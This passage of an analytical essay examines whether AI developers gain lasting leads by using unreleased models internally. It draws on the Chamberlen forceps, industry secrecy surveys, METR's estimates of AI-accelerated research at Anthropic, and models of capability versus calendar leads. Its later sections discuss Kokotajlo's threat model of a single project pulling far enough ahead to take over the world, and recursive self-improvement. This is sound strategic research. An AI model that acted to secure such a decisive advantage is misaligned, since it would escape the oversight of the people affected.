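The Chamberlens had less success when they tried to sell the secret itself. Gooch's *A Practical Compendium of Midwifery* describes a petition to the House of Commons in which Hugh's father hinted that he would disclose the method if Parliament paid him. A later occupant of the family's old house in Essex found the petition among papers hidden there. In 1670 Hugh went to Paris, hoping to sell the secret to the French government. Mauriceau tested him on a woman whose pelvis was severely deformed. Hugh failed to deliver the baby, mother and child both died, and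 he went home without a sale.

The test in Paris was one way around Arrow's disclosure paradox, because it let the buyer judge the tool by its results without seeing it. But the buyer chose the test case, which may have been hopeless with any instrument. Hugh later found a buyer in the Netherlands, probably the obstetrician Hendrik van Roonhuysen. Banoub and colleagues say that Hugh handed over only one of the two blades. Buyers of a secret tool can evidently be cheated into thinking they have bought all of it.

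Historians disagree about how the secret got out. According to Banoub and colleagues, Hugh's son, Hugh the Younger, let it leak in the early 1700s because he had no male heir. But according to Dittrick Medical History Center's *Secrets! The curious history of the Chamberlen forceps*, the design had already leaked by the time the elder Hugh sold it. In the early 1720s the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn introduced forceps of his own. The English surgeon Chapman (1733) published the first account of the Chamberlen instrument in *An essay on the improvement of midwifery* and added a picture two years later. Practitioners still took some time to adopt the instrument widely.

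A century is a long lead for such a simple tool. It may have lasted partly because medical men of the period expected one another to have secrets. Aveling defended the family by pointing out that keeping methods private was then very common. But historians also remember the Chamberlens because their secret lasted so long. If rivals had copied the forceps within a year, few people would now think of them as a secret instrument. The case shows that a family could profit from a hidden tool for generations, but it is weak evidence of how often that happened.

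### Why a process is easier to hide than a product

Surveys of manufacturers cover many firms whose secrets never became famous. *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) reports a 1983 survey on how American firms protected the advantage from an innovation. The 650 research executives who responded, from 130 lines of business, scored how well each method worked in their industry, from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). They gave separate scores for new products and for new processes (ways of making things).

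| Method of protection | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 4.31 | 3.57 |
| Patents to prevent copying | 3.52 | 4.33 |
| Lead time | 5.11 | 5.41 |
| Moving quickly down the learning curve | 5.02 | 5.09 |
| Sales or service efforts | 4.55 | 5.59 |

Secrecy scored higher for processes than for products because a firm can keep a process inside its plant. A firm wants customers to see its product and learn what is good about it, and a competitor can buy one and take it apart. Patents scored lower for processes than for products. To patent a process, a firm has to publish details that competitors might never have discovered, and it may then struggle to find out whether they are using the process in their own plants.

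In 1994, Cohen, Nelson and Walsh put similar questions to managers of industrial research laboratories (*Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, 2000). They contacted 3,240 laboratories, received 1,478 responses and analysed 1,165, leaving out the smallest businesses. They asked what percentage of a firm's recent innovations each method had effectively protected, instead of using a seven-point score. Secrecy was clearly the most effective method for processes and was level with lead time for products, at just over 50 per cent each.

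This supports the earlier result less strongly than the rankings suggest. Secrecy scored the same for processes as for products, and it came out clearly ahead for processes because the other methods scored lower there. Cohen and colleagues still thought that processes were easier to keep secret because the public sees less of them, but their figures don't show that secrecy protected a larger share of processes.

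Firms also seem to have become more secretive between the two surveys. Cohen and colleagues compared 33 industries that appeared in both, using only the larger firms from their own sample. For products, secrecy ranked first or second in none of these industries in 1983 but in 24 of them in 1994. For processes, the number rose from 12 to 31. Cohen and colleagues did not know why, but they pointed out that a firm can use secrecy until it launches a product and then rely on a patent or on being first. An unreleased model that a company intends to sell is in the first of these two stages.

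A model that its developer uses only in-house is much like a secret process. Once released, it is more like a product, since rivals can buy access and study its answers. They still can't take it apart as they could a pump, unless the developer also publishes the weights. The training methods remain secret even after release.

The surveys suggest that private use protects a developer better than release does, though perhaps not by much. The scores are managers' opinions, and Levin and colleagues found that even people in the same industry often disagreed. The surveys also don't show how long the protection lasts, but economists have separately measured how quickly industrial information leaks.

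The executives in the 1983 survey rated secrecy below two other ways of protecting even processes: lead time and moving quickly down the learning curve, which means getting better at making something by making a lot of it. For processes, the scores for these two methods also tended to rise and fall with the score for secrecy. One explanation is that a firm with a hidden process keeps improving it through use, while its competitors have nothing to learn from. But a complicated process might be both hard to copy and slow to master, and then the scores would move together even if secrecy didn't help the firm learn.

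### Tools that help to make better tools

In these cases, learning by use comes closest to a lead that reinforces itself, but not very close. Leeuwenhoek improved his lenses himself, and he could use one lens to help make another only in a limited way. A maker could melt dozens of tiny lenses in an evening, as *Tiny lenses* explains, and then use a larger, weaker one to pick out the roundest and clearest. However powerful his microscope was, he still had to decide what to try next and make and mount the lenses himself.

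The Chamberlens also modified their forceps over the generations. A successful delivery might have taught them something about the shape of the blades, but they still had to design the next version themselves. Factories are somewhat closer to the AI case, because a firm can use an accurate machine tool to cut parts for a more accurate one. But engineers have traditionally designed the new tool, and a better cutting machine did not make them think any faster.

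A developer can give a model some of the design work as well, and the claim in step 4 that a lead can compound depends on how much this speeds up the research. We can't estimate that effect from the microscopes or the forceps, because their owners could not hand over the work of inventing to them. These cases show that people can profit from a tool for years without showing it to anyone, but they probably understate how much a lead could grow if the tool also did some of the research.

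## What a developer gains by using an unreleased model in its own research

An AI model, unlike a microscope, can take over some of the research that leads to a better version of itself. Step 3 of the argument is that a developer gains by using an unreleased model this way.

The best public evidence comes from Anthropic, which seems to be improving its models about twice as fast as it did before late 2025. Help from AI probably explains a good part of the speedup, though researchers disagree about how much. There is far less evidence about how much of that help is unavailable to Anthropic's rivals.

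### How a model helps to build its successor

AI researchers spend much of their time on small experiments. A researcher thinks of a change to the training method, writes the code to try it, trains a small model and checks whether the change helped. If it did, it may go into the next large training run.

A model can write the code, start the runs, fix them when they crash and analyse the results. The developer can also run many copies at once, each on a different idea, without hiring anyone. An Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

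Computing power limits how much the model can speed up research. Every copy of the model runs on chips that the developer could otherwise use to serve customers or train its next model. Experiments need chips too, and faster coding doesn't shorten a week-long training run. If a team has ten times as many ideas but can test only twice as many, most of the extra ideas have to wait.

Research also requires deciding which ideas get computing power, and so far people have mostly made those decisions. In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Mythos Preview, a model it was using internally but had not released to the public. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, quotes Anthropic's statement in the card that the speed-up from AI was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". This was still broadly true in October. According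 to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

Because of these limits, a claim about uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies the pace of work, means little unless we know which work it refers to. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Ryan Greenblatt, gives a useful definition for individual researchers. A company's researcher uplift is four if it would give up its AI tools in exchange for its staff doing everything at four times the speed, including thinking, writing and holding meetings.

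Speeding up researchers by some factor helps more than increasing their number by the same factor, because ten people rarely get as much done as one person working ten times as fast. The company's overall progress normally speeds up much less than its researchers do, because chips and experiments don't get faster with them.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, putting the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the project. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI, which it used mostly to analyse the data. METR did not ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models itself.

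Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on tasks with a clear goal and a gradable result about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was very uncertain, and METR wrote that it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The evidence that METR could publish rests mainly on an index. The research group Epoch AI designed the Epoch Capabilities Index to combine results from many benchmarks into a single score, and Anthropic keeps its own version that includes its unreleased models. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025.

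| Analysis | New pace divided by old pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, using unpublished evidence as well | about 2 |

The main estimate is that Anthropic made roughly two years of progress in one year. This is less certain than the confidence interval suggests, because the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumed distribution of question difficulty. When METR changed the assumed distribution, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

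METR suggested two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and then carried on at its old pace. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Including the recent unreleased models makes that harder to argue and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, redrew the chart and found that a jump with Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace also fits well.

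METR based its judgement on more than the index, but outsiders cannot see most of the other evidence. Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures of its progress, estimates of how fast its methods were improving, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whom Brinsa quotes, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as protection against competitors. The redactions are at least consistent with step 3, since a company has more reason to hide how it speeds up its research if the methods work.

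Seeing the redacted evidence might not settle the matter. METR noted that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to read it. Any evaluator in this position also warrants ordinary caution. One member of the team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked the member's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

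But outsiders know even less when they rely on the company alone. According to Brinsa, Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled its pace. In the private version of the same report, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under 2x. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2x. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97x from one of the indicators in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models Anthropic had on 15 July might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

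### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration still under way in October. It called this estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR was more confident in ruling out the explanation that Anthropic had simply increased its training compute faster than before. It also thought causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

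One of those causes may have been a better way of training models. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited that acceleration to AI doing the research, because AI agents were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so Anthropic may just have been getting the same benefit a year later.

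This explanation fits some of the other evidence. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI progress and attributed it to reasoning models. If Anthropic was slow to adopt the new training, its old pace was unusually low, which would exaggerate the later change. Slow adoption might also help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers. OpenAI's faster pace also lasted after the initial change, so Anthropic's lasting does not prove that AI is sustaining it.

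METR's judgement still deserves some weight, because its staff saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not. They also distinguished what started the acceleration from what was keeping it going a year later. But Anthropic redacted their reasons for thinking that AI had become the main cause.

Anthropic attributed the jump in ability that came with Mythos Preview to human research, not to AI. It added in the system card that even if AI had caused the change, the AI responsible would have been an earlier model, because Mythos Preview could not have helped to create itself. Redwood Research thought this was a reason for more concern, not less, because if a weaker model had produced a large acceleration, a stronger one should produce a larger one.

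The evidence is harder to interpret because using a new model in research takes time to show results. Researchers need time to learn what the model can do, and more time passes before their work appears in the next one. Anthropic and METR could both be right, because Anthropic's statement was about a model it had built mostly with tools from 2025, whereas METR was judging the company's work up to October 2026.

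### From a doubled pace to a tenfold researcher uplift

If AI really has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers much more than twofold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) used three steps to estimate a speedup of about tenfold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

1. **Progress is the product of training compute and better methods.** If a new method gets the same performance from half the compute, it is worth as much as doubling the compute. Suppose that better methods normally provide two thirds of each year's progress and more training compute provides the other third. To double the total without buying compute any faster, methods must provide five thirds where they used to provide two thirds, which is 2.5 times as much. If each normally provides half, methods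 must improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three, to allow for doubt about how large the speed-up is and how much of it comes from AI.

2. **Finding better methods takes labour and experiments in equal measure.** In the simple formula that Cotra uses, the pace of improvement is the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of the compute for experiments. If the compute for experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up. Methods that improve two to three times as fast therefore need a researcher uplift of four to nine.

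3. **Ideas get harder to find.** A company that works faster also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Before AI helped much, it could make up for this by hiring more people and buying more chips. To sustain a doubled pace without speeding up either, it needs an uplift that keeps growing. After several months, Cotra thinks, the necessary uplift may be about ten, though she regards much higher or lower figures as plausible.

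An uplift of ten would mean that Anthropic's researchers could do ten days' work in one day. Cotra doubts that the company could have sped up its research this much by hiring more people, no matter how many.

The result depends heavily on step 2. Redwood Research prefers a formula that gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute for experiments 0.45, but it considers weights of 0.7 and 0.3, either way round, somewhat plausible. The weights are exponents, so a modest change makes a large difference. The table shows the researcher uplift that each pair of weights would require, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

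| Weight on labour | Weight on experiments | Methods improve 2 times as fast | 2.5 times | 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 10 | 21 | 39 |

If experiments matter more than Cotra assumes, the required uplift is higher. With a weight of only 0.3 on labour, researchers would need to work at least ten times as fast, and perhaps almost forty times. This could mean that AI is helping more than anyone realises, but it could equally mean that AI labour did not cause the doubling by itself, because a fortyfold uplift is hard to believe when people still make the important decisions.

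A smaller acceleration changes the answer just as much. If METR's figure of 1.4 is closer to the truth and methods normally provide two thirds of progress, methods would need to improve only 1.6 times as fast. With equal weights, the researcher uplift would then be about 2.6.

Cotra's calculation also assumes that Anthropic did not start adding compute for experiments faster than before. Tadepalli (2026) questions this in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, each extra chip becomes more useful, so Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to buy more. METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out, because the compute for a final training run is separate from that used for earlier experiments.

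If labour and compute for experiments both rise 2.5-fold above their old trends, methods improve 2.5 times as fast, whatever weights the two are given. The researchers then need an uplift of only 2.5, instead of the five or six in the middle rows of the table. Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once the extra compute is counted. AI would still be what made the extra chips worth buying, but a developer that couldn't afford them would get much less from the same model.

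Figures on how Anthropic divides its computing power would help settle this, and Anthropic proposes to measure and report them. METR had also planned to check how the company divided compute between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

### What staff report, and what their code suggests

Cotra found support in informal polls of Anthropic staff, who voted with emoji on the company's Slack in October. On average, they said the most capable internal model made them about twelve times as fast at their own work. That is close to Cotra's figure of ten, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

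People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In an early 2025 experiment, METR randomly chose which tasks experienced programmers could use AI for. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had slowed them down by about 20 per cent. Inexperience with the tools explains some of this, as Kwa notes, and Anthropic's staff are hardly inexperienced now. But the programmers got the direction of the effect wrong even after doing the tasks themselves.

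Company surveys have had other problems. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, which cited a staff survey as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of this kind. METR thought readers could learn very little from the survey because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic was using the survey to argue that AI could not yet do much, so the criticism isn't only that surveys exaggerate uplift.

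The argument over Mythos Preview shows that a survey figure means little without a definition of what it measures. In March 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a median fourfold increase in their output with the model. Redwood Research calculated that if the true researcher uplift were four, methods would improve 2.15 times as fast and overall progress would be 1.75 times as fast. Greenblatt did not believe the true uplift was that high and guessed it was about 1.55, which under the same formula would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

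Anthropic evidently also discounted the fourfold figure. It estimated that doubling overall progress would require an uplift of about fortyfold, roughly ten times what it observed. Redwood Research thought that an uplift of about fivefold, taken at face value, would be enough. Even if the two had agreed on the survey result, they would have disagreed widely about what it implied for Anthropic's progress.

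The sceptics' predictions have not held up especially well since then. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, well below METR's central estimate. Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more when it released Opus 5.5 in September. Doubts about a survey are a reason to ignore its estimate, but they don't justify assuming that the real speed-up is small.

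Kwa tried to avoid relying on opinions by using the amount of code people produced. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each added eight times as much code per day as contributors did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend about half their time coding and that AI did not help with the other half. A standard economic formula then gives a researcher uplift of the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

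The estimated uplift hardly depends on how easily researchers can substitute coding for their other work. Perhaps AI has made coding 23 times as fast, and researchers have cut it to 17 per cent of their time because their other work limits their progress. Or perhaps AI has made coding only about four times as fast, but they now spend 95 per cent of their time on it. Either would produce eight times as much code, and the uplift would be about 2.8 in the first case and 3.1 in the second.

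The quality of the code matters more. In METR's 2025 experiment, programmers using AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task. If Anthropic's code has become similarly verbose, the uplift falls to around two. Staff may also be writing things they wouldn't have bothered with before, such as a web page for monitoring their agents. After allowing for such problems, Kwa gave a central estimate of about 2.5 and noted that others at METR disagreed with the modelling.

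An uplift of 2.5 would raise Anthropic's overall pace by a factor of about 1.4 on Redwood Research's formula. That is well below METR's factor of two, although the 2.5 figure covers an earlier period and leaves out any help with work other than coding. Code output was also rising quickly, and Kwa thought it might have passed ten times the old level by the end of June. But the researcher uplift would have had to quadruple by October to get from Kwa's estimate to Cotra's. It seems more likely that the uplift rose by less and that extra experiments, new hires or better training methods account for some of the acceleration.

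Even the lower estimates support the basic form of step 3, that Anthropic's internal use of AI has noticeably sped up its research. There is also no clear sign that this gain is about to level off. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

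### How much of the gain rivals cannot get

None of these figures measures exclusive uplift, the part of the speed-up that rivals can't get from the models available to them. Suppose an unreleased model doubles its developer's pace of research, while the best models open to a rival multiply the rival's pace by 1.6. The developer's private advantage is then 2 / 1.6 = 1.25, so it gets through 25 per cent more research than it would with its rival's tools.

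The result is sensitive to both numbers. If AI accounts for only 80 per cent of the extra pace, the developer's uplift is 1.8 and the advantage falls to about 1.13. If the models available to the rival improve until they also double its pace, the advantage disappears. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested models that anyone can use and found that they are improving rapidly at skills that matter for AI research, so a rival's uplift is rising too.

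The advantage a developer gains also depends on the rival. A university laboratory can use only the models that companies sell or give away, but OpenAI has unreleased models of its own. If those help OpenAI as much as Anthropic's help Anthropic, the models give both companies an advantage over the university but not over each other.

Some of a large company's advantage comes from its computing power rather than from secrecy. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates that AI companies run their own models with something like 10,000 times the computing power ordinary users have. The figure is rough, but a company with that much could do far more than an outsider with the same model. The company would keep this complementary asset after releasing the model.

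Nobody has published a direct measurement of how much a developer gains from a model only it can use, but Kwa's figures on code are indirect evidence. Compared with 2021 to 2024, Anthropic's staff produced 2.5 times as much code per person in the last quarter of 2025, when they probably had Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and 5.8 times as much in the next quarter, when they had Mythos Preview. The public could not use Mythos Preview, so the increase between the two quarters gives a rough idea of what a private model added.

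Anthropic's code output was 2.5 times the old level in the earlier quarter and 5.8 times in the later one. Under Kwa's square-root rule, that gives a researcher uplift of about 1.6 and 2.4, which Redwood Research's formula converts to an overall pace of about 1.2 and 1.4 times normal. So code output more than doubled between the two quarters, but Anthropic's overall pace rose by only about 20%.

That estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. It attributes the whole increase to Mythos Preview, although staff were getting better at working with AI agents and may have been writing more code of little value. Some of them may also have used Opus 4.6 before its release, in which case the earlier quarter already included some private help. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out Mythos Preview's work outside coding, and a stronger model might help most with analysis or choosing experiments.

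The advantage also varies from one model to the next. dprkay noticed two unreleased models on METR's chart that had the same dates as public ones and scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. At Anthropic's recent rate of 29 points a year, that is about three weeks of progress, so a rival using the public version would have missed very little, at least on the tasks in the index. Mythos Preview was further ahead of what outsiders could use, and Greenblatt complained in the spring that this made its effects especially hard to estimate from public models.

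Anthropic could learn more from its Slack polls by asking staff how much the best released model speeds them up, as well as how much the best internal one does. Staff may exaggerate both numbers, but if they do so to a similar degree, the ratio would still be informative. METR had better material than polls, including the date when most employees got access to each unreleased model. Comparing those dates with measures of research progress could show whether work sped up when a private model arrived, and how much larger the speedup was than when outsiders got a similar model. But Anthropic probably redacted many of the measures needed for that comparison.

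## Whether private use makes a lead longer or only larger

A developer whose unreleased model doubles its pace of research gets further ahead of its rivals in what it can do, but that doesn't necessarily mean they need longer to catch up. Step 4 of the argument, the claim that a lead can reinforce itself, doesn't distinguish a larger lead from a longer one. Kokotajlo didn't either when he first made the case in 2019, and as far as he could tell, none of his many critics noticed.

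A capability lead is the set of abilities or ideas that the leader has and the follower lacks. A calendar lead is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current position. An unreleased model can enlarge the capability lead without lengthening the calendar lead.

### Kokotajlo's mistake

In Kokotajlo's model of projects that publish or hoard their ideas, the project with the largest hoard pulls further and further ahead. From this he concluded that if AI progress resembled the Industrial Revolution but ran ten to a hundred times faster, there was at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project could get far enough ahead to take over the world.

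In January 2021 he wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that this argument was wrong. In the model, the leader's lead in ideas grows, but his conclusion needed a lead in time, of somewhere between 0.3 and 3 years. The lead in years is the number of extra ideas the leader has, divided by the number the follower gains in a year. If everyone starts to innovate ten times as fast, the leader needs ten times as many hoarded ideas to stay the same number of years ahead.

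Kokotajlo compared two projects that share nothing to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows because the first car is always going faster, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after it.

Most projects don't hoard everything, though. Kokotajlo imagined a leader that gets 90 per cent of its new ideas from public work, and likened that work to a strong wind behind both cars. The front car gains a little distance, but both cars are soon going so fast that the second can cover it in very little time. He thought that for a leader producing only a small fraction of general progress, keeping a three-year lead throughout the acceleration would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years in the twentieth century. He still thought a company doing 30 per cent of the important research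 at the start could probably get far enough ahead.

### Three cases with numbers

Suppose that a firm normally gains ten ideas a month, and that all ideas are equally useful.

Two firms follow the same path at ten ideas a month, and one is six months, or 60 ideas, ahead. At a certain point on the path, a firm can build a model that doubles its pace to 20 ideas a month. The leader reaches that point first. For the next six months it gains 20 ideas a month while the follower gains ten, which widens the gap to 120 ideas. Then the follower builds the same kind of model. It now needs six months to gain 120 ideas, so it is still six months behind.

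Now suppose that the firms start level but only one has a model that doubles its pace. After six months it has gained 120 ideas and the other firm 60. The follower can gain the missing 60 in six months at its old pace, or in three with an equally good model. Private use created the whole lead, but the calendar lead halves as soon as the follower has such a model.

Finally, suppose that both firms get nine ideas a month from public work. The leader finds one more itself, and the follower, with less to build on, finds 0.9. The leader starts 60 ideas ahead, which the follower would need about six months to gain. If the pace of all public and private research then doubles, the leader is 62 ideas ahead after a year, but the follower can gain that many in just over three months. If the pace rises tenfold, the leader is 72 ideas ahead after a year, and the follower can gain that many in about three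 weeks.

| Case | Ideas ahead at start | Ideas ahead at end | Calendar lead at start | Calendar lead at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same path, each firm doubles its pace at the same point | 60 | 120 | 6 months | 6 months |
| Level start, leader alone doubles its pace for six months | 0 | 60 | none | 6 months, or 3 if the follower then doubles too |
| Mostly public progress, all research doubles in pace | 60 | 62 | 6 months | 3 months |
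| Mostly public progress, all research speeds up tenfold | 60 | 72 | 6 months | 3 weeks |

Secrecy helps the leader because a follower that has to build its own model before speeding up does much worse than one that speeds up on the same day as the leader. Suppose the leader on the shared path had released its model as soon as it was ready, and the follower had got as much help from it as the leader did. Both firms would have doubled their pace at the same time. The gap would have stayed at 60 ideas, and the follower could have covered it in three months.

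Keeping the model private preserved the leader's six-month lead, which release would have cut in half. This supports part of step 4, since private use made the lead longer than it would otherwise have been. But the lead was no longer than before the leader had the model, so having a lead did not make it grow month by month.

### What lengthens a calendar lead

A calendar lead grows only if the follower takes longer than the leader did to do the same research. An unreleased model doesn't guarantee this, because the follower may have an equally good model by the time it reaches that research.

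If the follower never gets a comparable tool, the lead grows steadily. In the earlier example of exclusive uplift, the leader did 25 per cent more research than it would have with its rival's tools, so its calendar lead over an otherwise equal rival would grow by about a week every month.

A follower might stay slower partly because it has less computing power. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled what happens if the leading country stops developing more capable AI and a follower carries on. In the main example, the follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to reach the leader's position. If it has as much computing power as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months.

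Growth in computing power can also help the follower, which makes the same progress later, when it has more chips. If both countries in Gan's example pause but keep adding chips, a follower that breaks the pause after one year needs 8.6 months to close the gap in capability, while one that breaks it after two years needs 5.7 months to close the same gap.

The leader might also have a tool that its rivals can't rebuild when they reach the same point, such as a model that depends on data only the leader holds. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* mentions some advantages like this that grow with success. More users may supply more data, and talented people and investors prefer a project they know is ahead. But these advantages come from customers and a reputation, so a company that hides its best work may lose some of them.

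A third possibility is that the leader uses what its rivals publish but publishes nothing itself. Suppose two firms each find one idea a month and get eight more from public work elsewhere. If the follower publishes its own idea and the leader doesn't, the leader gains ten ideas a month and the follower nine. The calendar lead then grows by about 1.3 months a year. The follower can stop this growth by no longer publishing its ideas.

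### Whether a firm can afford to keep its technology in-house

Paul Christiano, the AI researcher whose forecast Kokotajlo had taken as his premise, objected in the comments on the 2019 post that the model left out trade. Companies constantly pay to use one another's private innovations. A project that sells its technology earns money to buy chips, energy and other firms' technology, and Christiano expected it to move far faster than one that used its innovations only in-house. He thought this would be true even if every idea were public, because a project also needs physical capital to use ideas.

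Kokotajlo replied that hoarding would hold a project back only in the long run. DeepMind, the AI company owned by Google's parent, had never made a profit and was by his account losing about a billion dollars a year, so a leading project could evidently run on its backers' money for some time. He expected investors to be even more patient with a company that seemed only a few years from human-level AI.

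In a fast-growing economy, though, a few years is a long time. Kokotajlo accepted later in the discussion that the people rich enough to fund the leading project one year might be poor compared with those who could fund it the next. A project that sold nothing would then lose its lead as its share of the funding shrank. He suggested that a government could avoid this by taxing the whole economy to pay for a secret project. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* notes that Christiano also found it plausible that a major nation could pull decisively ahead, but not that a company could.

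Another commenter, Wei Dai, suggested that a company could sell the use of its technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. This is easier with AI than with most technologies, and it weakens the trade objection considerably.

The same disagreement returned in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which considers whether the country that leads in AI could dominate through economic growth alone. In it, Tom Davidson argued that companies in the leading country could earn far more in the short term by also producing and selling their technology abroad.

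In a LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Kokotajlo agreed that the leading company would sell its technology. But he expected it to keep its best AI in-house and sell only the second-best, which would still be better than anything its rivals had. Davidson pointed out that this would be harder if two projects were about equally advanced, because competition could lead them to sell access to AI that customers could use for a wide range of work, including copying.

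Christiano's objection is therefore strong against a company that sells nothing, but much weaker against one that holds back only its newest model. The second company still earns most of the income it would lose by selling nothing. However, selling its older models also gives its rivals a better tool, which reduces the part of its uplift that they don't share.

### How fast followers learn from the leader

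In Gan's model, a follower learns from the leader as well as making its own discoveries. Learning from the leader closes about a tenth of the remaining capability gap each month, so the follower learns quickly while it is far behind and more slowly as it gets close. That is why it needs 12 months to catch a leader that stopped only six months ahead.

Copying also limits how much a leader gains by going faster. Suppose the leader advances at a steady speed *v*, the follower's own research carries it forward at speed *a*, and copying closes a share *d* of the gap each month. Gan derives a steady gap of (*v* − *a*)/*d*. Both sides then move at speed *v*, so the calendar lead is the gap divided by *v*, or (1 − *a*/*v*)/*d* months.

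With Gan's figure of 10.6 per cent for *d*, a leader twice as fast as the follower's own research settles 4.7 months ahead. If the leader doubles its speed again and the follower's own research gets no faster, the capability gap triples, but the calendar lead grows only to 7.1 months. The calendar lead never settles above 9.4 months, however fast the leader goes.

These numbers depend heavily on the 10.6 per cent, which nobody has measured. Gan chose it to fit a lead of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months, both taken from a scenario based on judgement. In a simpler version of the calculation, changing the assumed lead makes a large difference. If the catch-up time is 12 months, a starting lead of four months would mean that 94 per cent of the follower's progress comes from copying, while a lead of eight months would mean 58 per cent.

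Public leaderboards provide some evidence on copying. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) compared developers' new models with the ones they replaced, one kind of capability at a time. Developers improved more where they had been behind. But among developers whose old models were equally good, those facing a stronger rival did not produce stronger new models. Weak areas may just be easier to improve, though the study could not test that explanation.

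This is only weak evidence against copying. The estimated effect of one extra point in the best rival's score was −0.078 points, with a standard error of 0.116, so the data are compatible with a gain of up to about 0.15 points. Developers might also copy general methods that help in every category, which a comparison between categories could easily miss.

If AI speeds up research, it may speed up copying too. Kokotajlo doubted this in his exchange with Davidson, because leaking, spying and taking products apart happen at a human pace. If one country's research ran at a hundred times the normal speed, engineers elsewhere would still need months or years to work out how its products were made, and by then the products would probably be obsolete. Davidson saw no reason why copying should speed up less than invention, since copiers start with clues.

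They had been imagining different followers. Kokotajlo granted that countries with equally capable AI might copy almost a hundred times as fast, but he had been thinking of a follower with much weaker AI, or none. In Gan's formula, if the follower's AI doubled the share of the gap that copying closes each month, the ceiling on the calendar lead would fall from 9.4 months to 4.7.

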